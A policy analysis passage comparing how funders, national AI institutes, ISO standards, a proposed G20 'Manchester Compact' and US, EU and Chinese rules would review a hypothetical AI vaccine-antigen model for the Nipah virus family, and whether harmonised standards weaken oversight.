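National standards bodies from the United States and China take part in the committee behind these documents, which gives the documents wider political backing than most proposals. The documents are voluntary unless a law, customer or funder requires them. A funder could make certification a condition of its grants, but two certified developers could still accept very different levels of risk, as signatories to the EU code can. Certification would also burden small institutions most. If it cost $20,000, it would use 2% of a $1 million grant but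 40% of a $50,000 one.

A common limit on risk would need common tests, which national AI institutes have begun to develop. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's government body for testing advanced AI, their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

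Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This matters for an international minimum because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. In July 2026, the network published guidance on automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers without direct human judgement. The guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

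The network produces measurements but does not pass judgement on models or weigh their benefits, and it has no power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements, although it hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards. NIST (2026), the American member's parent agency, said in February that its AI centre would use the network to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement.

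Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more power. Under their proposed treaty, developers of models above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But the British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues review deal with this by requiring developers to prove safety, so that weak evidence counts against a model. That would allow fewer dangerous models through, but it could also block useful ones simply because the tests are poor.

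### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to turn some of this technical work into a political agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
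2. developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
3. independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
4. the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail would do most to align reviews, because it would add an outside check in every participating country. But Burnham's outline does not specify which models would need checking, what would count as a failure or who would enforce the agreement. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new standards before the G20's December summit in Miami. The fourth guardrail refers to benefits as a goal for AI as a whole, not as something to weigh in each review.

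The United States may resist. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported on September 1 that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain could try to avoid that dispute by relying on existing institutes, and Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the foreign policy think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, whereas the network of institutes does not currently include China.

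Getting both countries to sign may require weaker terms. In a 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues wanted governments to harmonise their standards so that developers could not avoid them by moving. But they also thought the countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluations first, even if that made standards somewhat less uniform. On that view, a strict agreement among a few leading countries could be worth more than a vague one across the whole G20, provided those few include the countries where the riskiest models are made.

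### Which proposals weigh benefits

| Proposal | What triggers a review | Who reviews | Who enforces | Role of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | Each body decides | Each body decides | Nobody | A general aim |
| Mandatory model evaluation | Computing power or sensitive data | Government agency | National governments | Presumption of openness |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | New pathogen data | Local committees and a national board | Governments or funders | Weighed when setting the tiers |
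| If-then thresholds | A hazardous capability | Depends on who adopts them | Depends on who adopts them | Can influence the choice of response |
| Global Risk Index | Researchers' survey of tools | Researchers | Nobody | Not scored |
| ISO/IEC standards | The organisation's own criteria | The organisation, sometimes with auditors | Customers, funders or laws that require them | Recorded in impact assessments |
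| Network of AI institutes | Members' joint projects | National institutes | Nobody | Not assessed |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Independent experts | Undecided | A general aim |

None of these proposals requires a reviewer to find that a particular project's benefits exceed its risks. BDLs come closest to a binding judgement, but the Pathogen Data Board would make that judgement for a whole class of data. Under ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation considers the benefits and harms of a single system together and draws its own conclusion. The Global Risk Index and the institutes' tests cover only risk or performance.

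Lu and Lewis's criticism that policymakers treat benefits as whatever remains after controlling risks therefore applies to most of the list. Suppose 2,000 laboratories use a vaccine-design model, and a Red rating leads its host to introduce identity checks. If a tenth of them give up because the checks take too long, 200 laboratories lose a useful tool. An assessment that scores only misuse would include the reduction in risk but not this loss.

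Proponents can reasonably reply that the index is meant to show which tools need a deeper assessment, and that this assessment can consider benefits. Mandatory evaluations and the higher data tiers would affect only a small part of biology, which limits how much good research they could obstruct. Governments may also find it easier to agree on harms than on benefits, since almost all of them reject biological weapons, but they fund science for different reasons. But even a minimum that deals only with risk could require reviewers to record how many legitimate users a restriction would exclude and how long the others would have to wait.

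## One project under every set of rules

The vaccine-antigen model in the CEPI example had one funder and no foreign partners. Suppose the group building it works at an American university and expands the project. NIH awards the group a grant, CEPI and a private foundation each pay part of the cost, and an AI company donates computing time. A German team, paid from a Horizon Europe grant, prepares the training data, and a team at a Chinese university helps design the model. The rest of the plan stays the same, so the model is trained on data from the virus family that includes Nipah, nobody does laboratory work, and the group publishes the weights.

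The table shows how each set of rules would apply, assuming that the foundation follows NTI's guidance and that China is on the American list of entities of concern.

| Rules | Review triggered? | When | By whom | How benefits count | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Yes, because of the Chinese partner | Before the grant | NIH | Not at all | No federal money |
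| CEPI's AI form | Yes | Before the grant, with later updates | The applicant, then CEPI staff | Rated against risk, with no cut-off | No CEPI money |
| NTI's guidance | Only under the foundation's own rules | Before the grant | The foundation | The foundation decides | No foundation money |
| UKRI or Wellcome | Only if one of them also pays | Before the grant | The applicant, then the funder | UKRI: must significantly outweigh risks. Wellcome: no threshold | No money from that funder |
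| Stanford's ESR | Only if HAI also pays | Before HAI releases the money | A faculty panel | Considered with risks, no threshold | HAI can withhold its money |
| Horizon Europe | Yes | Before the grant | The applicant, then ethics experts and security screeners | Scored separately | No EU money |
| AI company's framework | No, it covers the company's own models | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | – | – | – | – |
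| California and New York laws | No, the model uses too little computing | – | – | – | – |
| China's ethics rules | Yes | Before work starts | The Chinese university's committee | Risks must be reasonable relative to benefits | The Chinese team cannot start |
| US DNA screening | No, nobody orders DNA | – | – | – | – |

NIH, CEPI, the foundation, the European Commission and the Chinese committee would all examine the project. Only the Chinese committee could forbid any of the work, since the others could do no more than withhold money.

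### How one partner decides the American answer

NIH would have to refuse the grant, however safe or useful the model is, because the July policy's exemption for purely computational work does not apply when an entity of concern is involved. A related NIH rule on human tissue and blood samples suggests which countries officials have in mind. The Cancer Letter's *NIH announces restrictions on human biospecimen sharing with China* lists the countries under that rule as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

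The group could try to keep NIH's money in the United States and let the Chinese university pay its own team, but it is unclear whether this would work. The U.S. Government defines the prohibited research by where it takes place and which foreign institution or person conducts it, so the American team's share might still qualify for funding. But NIH's notice to grant holders extends the prohibition to research "conducted in or involving" such countries or entities.

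NIH also considers a project partly foreign if a significant scientific element takes place abroad. Work that leads to a foreign co-author usually counts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers. When NIH suspended dangerous gain-of-function projects in June 2025, the suspension covered even collaborations that NIH did not fund. An unpaid Chinese co-author could therefore put the grant at risk.

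The prohibition would do little to keep the finished model from the Chinese team, who could download the published weights like anyone else.

The Chinese university's ethics committee would carry out a separate review. Under the 2026 measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, the team would have three working days to appeal a refusal, and the committee would have to issue a new decision within seven working days if the grounds were sufficient. The measures cover work done in China, so a final refusal would not stop the American and German teams.

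Under the 2023 rules, which CSET translated, a joint project must also pass any ethics review that a partner's country requires. The American prohibition is a condition on funding, not an ethics review, so the committee could approve the project while NIH refused to fund it. Neither reviewer would learn from the other's decision how dangerous the model is.

The AI company might know more than any of the funders about what a model of this size can do, but none of these rules requires it to assess the project. NIH would at least learn about the donation, because the July policy reminds researchers to disclose outside support, including in-kind support.

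The EU AI Act probably does not apply, because the model produces protein sequences instead of language. This boundary is disputed. TechNews' *下一個 AI 危機是什麼？* (2026) reports an argument for treating the protein-design model ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies 480 biological models and identifies policy questions for the EU. But a model limited to one family of viruses is much less general than ESM3, so it would probably stay outside the Act even if the argument about ESM3 succeeded.

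### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what happens when the project changes. The versions with laboratory tests or a general-purpose model leave out the Chinese partner, whose involvement alone would require NIH to refuse them.

| Version | NIH | CEPI | Foundation using NTI's guidance | European rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | Must refuse | AI form | Own rules | Horizon appraisal | Committee review |
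| No Chinese partner | Can fund | AI form | Own rules | Horizon appraisal | None |
| Harmless protein fragments tested | Can probably fund | AI form, laboratory score of 5 | No method for AI-designed products | Horizon appraisal | None |
| Altered live viruses tested | Central review or refusal | AI form, laboratory score of 5 and a justification | No method for AI-designed products | Horizon appraisal, with closer security screening | None |
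| Original project without federal money | No decision to make | AI form | Own rules | Horizon appraisal | Committee review |
| Built on a general-purpose model | Can fund | AI form | Own rules | Horizon appraisal, and the AI Act for the model's developer | None |

NIH can fund the same model if the Chinese partner is dropped. The lead scientist attests that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH checks that the German institution meets American standards. If the German team also wanted NIH money, it would need a linked award with its own lead investigator, under an application system that took effect in September 2025. Without the Chinese university, the project would no longer be reviewed by the Chinese committee, the only reviewer that had to approve the work before it could begin.

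Laboratory tests could be fairly harmless or very dangerous. The group might make fragments of viral protein and check whether antibodies attach to them. Or it might put the mutations its model predicts into live Nipah virus to see whether they help the virus escape antibodies.

The U.S. Government's definition separates these cases well because a component of a microorganism is a biological agent only if it can cause disease or other harm. The fragments cannot cause harm, so they should not need central review. The altered viruses could weaken a beneficial immune response and seriously harm society, so NIH would have to send the experiment to the central body or refuse it.

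Both experiments score 5 for laboratory work on CEPI's form. But CEPI also requires applicants to say whether the work is likely to produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential, and to justify it if so. Its staff could therefore tell the experiments apart if they read these answers as well as the scores. The foundation would get less help from NTI's guidance. Laboratory work takes the project past the guidance's first question, but the guidance does not cover AI-designed biological products.

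Either experiment would probably require synthetic DNA. The new American policy requires suppliers to screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, and a fragment of 300 amino acids takes 900 to encode. Harvard Medical School notes that NIH's grant holders must buy from approved suppliers by July 13, 2027, and that earlier requirements apply until the new policy is fully in force. A supplier might well flag a Nipah gene in both cases, even though the fragment is harmless.

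If the group returns to the original computational project with its Chinese partner and turns down NIH's money, the American prohibition no longer applies, although the people, data and model are the same. If the university has other federal life sciences grants, it has a duty to report privately funded work, but that duty would not normally cover a computation. If the group added the live-virus experiment, the university would have to report it, but the policy would not force the experiment to stop.

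If the American and German teams adapt a general-purpose model from the AI company instead of training their own, the company must manage the underlying model's risks under its own framework and, if the model is large enough, under European and state laws. The company can also decide whether the group gets a version with fewer restrictions. If it keeps the weights private, the group cannot publish them, which removes the main objection to the original plan.

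The company might still be subject to European law if it made a special version for the group and never sold it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is outside the AI Act just because they keep it in-house.

### What the reviews have in common

Every review starts with the people who want to do the work. They sign an attestation for NIH, complete CEPI's form, write a self-assessment for Horizon Europe or assess the risks for a Chinese committee. AI companies also test and assess their own models. Specialists then examine a smaller number of projects more closely, and the researchers or developers explain how they will reduce the risks. After that, reviewers in the United States and China normally check riskier projects at least once a year.

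Reviewers also need much of the same evidence: what the model does, what data it learned from, who will use it, how someone could misuse it and which safeguards the developers have tested. CEPI already refers applicants to other organisations' work, including the risk levels in the Global Risk Index and NIST's advice on managing misuse. The group could put most of this information in one file and add a short supplement for each reviewer.

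A mistake in a shared file could reach every reviewer, but so could a mistake in separate applications, since the same researchers would write them all. If they did not realise that their model could predict how viruses escape antibodies, they would probably leave this out of every application. Having several reviewers read the file gives more protection against such mistakes than having the researchers fill in a separate form for each reviewer.

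### Which remedies would work

The project reveals seven obstacles to aligning the reviews. A shared form would reduce some of them, but removing several would require legislation, and two would remain under any form or procedure.

| Obstacle | Shared form | Mutual recognition | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different triggers and definitions | Partly | No | Yes, if governments adopt the same definitions |
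| Evidence too sensitive or commercial to share | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unequal expertise and money | Partly | Helps with expertise | Only if it provides funding |
| Funders' power ends with their grants | No | No | Yes, within a country |
| Competition | No | No | Yes, within a country |
| Security rules that bar partners | No | No | Only if governments relax them |
| Disagreement over whose benefits count | No, but shows the disagreement | No | No |

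The rules conflict over the protein fragments because they use different definitions. NIH can treat the fragments as harmless, CEPI gives them the highest score for laboratory work, and the foundation has no method for assessing them. A shared form could record the facts that all three need, such as whether the fragments can cause disease. Each funder could then apply its own definition without asking the group to start again.

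The term "mitigation" can also mean different things to different funders. CEPI may accept a mitigation plan that leaves some risk, but the U.S. Government requires a plan to ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and stresses that it is "not a plan on how to allow" such work. A promise to alter live viruses only in a high-security laboratory might satisfy CEPI but would not satisfy NIH. A shared form with a single box for "mitigation" would hide this difference.

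Mutual recognition would not help, because a European decision that a project is ethical does not establish whether it is dangerous gain-of-function research. Governments would have to agree on the definitions. The American definition is an unpromising starting point, since Reardon reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared its vague wording would complicate those rules.

The group will find it difficult to share evidence from its misuse tests. The most convincing evidence might be a list of predicted mutations that help Nipah escape antibodies, which a malicious user would also want. Sending that list to all five reviewers would increase the risk they are supposed to assess. In the version built on a general-purpose model, the AI company might also refuse to reveal how its filters work, because rivals or attackers could use the details.

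One trusted evaluator could examine the full results and send the other reviewers a summary on a shared form. Those reviewers would have to accept the evaluator's findings but could still make their own decisions about the project. Laws could protect the confidential files but could not make governments trust each other with them. The new American review body must publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. If those reports give reasons, other funders could compare the body's judgement with their own without seeing the dangerous evidence.

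The organisations have unequal expertise. The foundation may have no biosecurity staff, and NTI's guidance gives it no method for computational projects. It could rely on CEPI's review, just as a Chinese institution without a committee can commission a service centre. This is the strongest case for mutual recognition, because the foundation would get a better review than it could do itself. However, nobody at the foundation would be likely to catch CEPI's mistakes.

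Recognition does not pay for safeguards, however. If a small laboratory in a poorer country joined the project to test the antigens, it would have to meet American standards before NIH could support its work. CEPI may help with such costs on its own projects. A law that imposed the same standards everywhere without funding to meet them would exclude some laboratories.

### Where forms and recognition cannot help

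When the group gives up its federal grant, NIH loses its power over the project. A shared form would not restore that power, and NIH would have no review for anyone else to recognise. Only legislation could make the same rules apply regardless of who funds the project. China's rules already cover both private and public research, but their effect depends on how strictly each committee applies them.

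Competition makes such legislation harder to pass. Suppose an American group and a Chinese group each want to alter a live virus to test the same vaccine idea. The American group may wait 90 days for the central review. A Chinese committee normally decides within 30 days, and if the project needs a second review, both are normally finished within about 60. The American group therefore has a reason to oppose longer reviews even if it considers them useful. AI companies face similar pressure from their rivals.

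A national law can remove this disadvantage among companies in one country by making all of them wait. Removing it between countries would take an international agreement with similar rules and enough inspection to show each country that the others were following them.

The Chinese partner is a harder problem because American officials prohibit the partnership for security reasons, so a better ethics review in China would not change their decision. Laboratory work would add more barriers. The group might want to test its antigens with blood from vaccinated people, but a policy in effect since October 2025 would bar it from sharing human samples with its Chinese partner (NIH, 2025). The BIOSECURE Act will also restrict the use of some equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern" in federally funded work (National Law Review). If officials put a Chinese DNA supplier in that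 category, it could lose business even if it screened every order perfectly.

These rules may reduce espionage or dependence on foreign suppliers, problems that a risk-benefit review of the model would not address. But they also prevent the joint projects through which American and Chinese reviewers could learn how far to trust each other's work. Governments could relax the restrictions for low-risk research, but a common review form gives them no reason to. For now, governments can work together more easily on technical standards and test methods than on reviewing an actual project.

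### Whose benefits count

Suppose the antigen model would save 300 lives a year in Asia, where most Nipah outbreaks have occurred, and none in the United States. Suppose also that its misuse would cause an expected 50 deaths a year worldwide, two of them American. A reviewer who counts everyone equally would see a net gain of 250 lives a year, but one who counts only Americans would see a net loss of two and refuse the project.

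Reviewers could take either view under the current rules. The U.S. Government wants funders to protect the nation's health and security and to ensure that taxpayer-funded research provides benefits, but does not specify whether lives saved abroad count equally. NTI tells funders to consider whether the people who benefit differ from those who bear the risk. Chinese committees must consider human well-being and sustainable social development. Anthropic's policy refers to the world at large.

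Applicants could list benefits and harms by country on a shared form, which would show reviewers where they disagree but not how much weight to give each country. Mutual recognition would require one funder to accept another's weighting, and a national law would probably favour the country that passed it. Reviewers who agree on every fact will sometimes reach different decisions because they weigh countries differently.

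### Whether a common standard sinks to the weakest level

Critics of harmonisation worry that the least careful body will set the standard for everyone, because the others need its agreement. The earlier cases offer some support for this. New York dropped its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks and adopted duties modelled on California's. Only three funders have signed the Bio Funders' Compact, even though it does not oblige them to refuse any project. BBSRC and MRC revised their joint policy on misuse without Wellcome, and UKRI now sets a stricter test for benefits than Wellcome does. The old agreement may have held the stricter members back, or views may simply have changed over twenty years.

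There are also counterexamples. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, and companies can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. OpenAI combined California and EU requirements in one framework instead of choosing the easier set. CEPI wrote a detailed policy of its own despite the Compact's weak wording.

DNA screening is the clearest counterexample. NTI notes that the American policy of November 2026 goes further than the framework it replaced, yet foreign suppliers must meet it to sell to American grant holders. The United States could raise the standard for these suppliers because it controlled their access to customers they wanted.

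Standards therefore seem most likely to fall when a body can refuse to join and lose little, and more likely to rise when a large buyer or market sets the terms. A global agreement on reviewing AI projects would resemble the Compact more than DNA screening, since no single funder controls access to research money worldwide.

For the antigen model, the weakest existing standard requires no review of its dangers. If the Chinese partner were not involved, NIH could accept this computational project based on an attestation. If every funder had to follow that approach, CEPI would have to drop its form for such projects. A common minimum would let CEPI keep the form, though its managers might decide that meeting the minimum was enough.

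The effect also depends on how many funders a project needs. Suppose four funders independently judge a dangerous version of the model and would stop it 60%, 50%, 40% and 0% of the time. The table shows its chance of going ahead if they agree that each must stop at least 30% of such projects.

| What the funders do | Project needs all four | Project needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their present standards | 12% | 100% |
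| Adopt the minimum, with stricter funders unchanged | 8% | 96% |
| All fall to the minimum | 24% | 99% |

If the stricter funders relax, a dangerous project that needs all four funders becomes twice as likely to go ahead, so the worry is justified for expensive collaborations like this one. For a cheap project that needs only one funder, the least careful funder already decides, so even a weak minimum helps slightly. Many biological models are cheap enough for one funder to support, and a minimum of 30% would still let nearly all the dangerous ones through.
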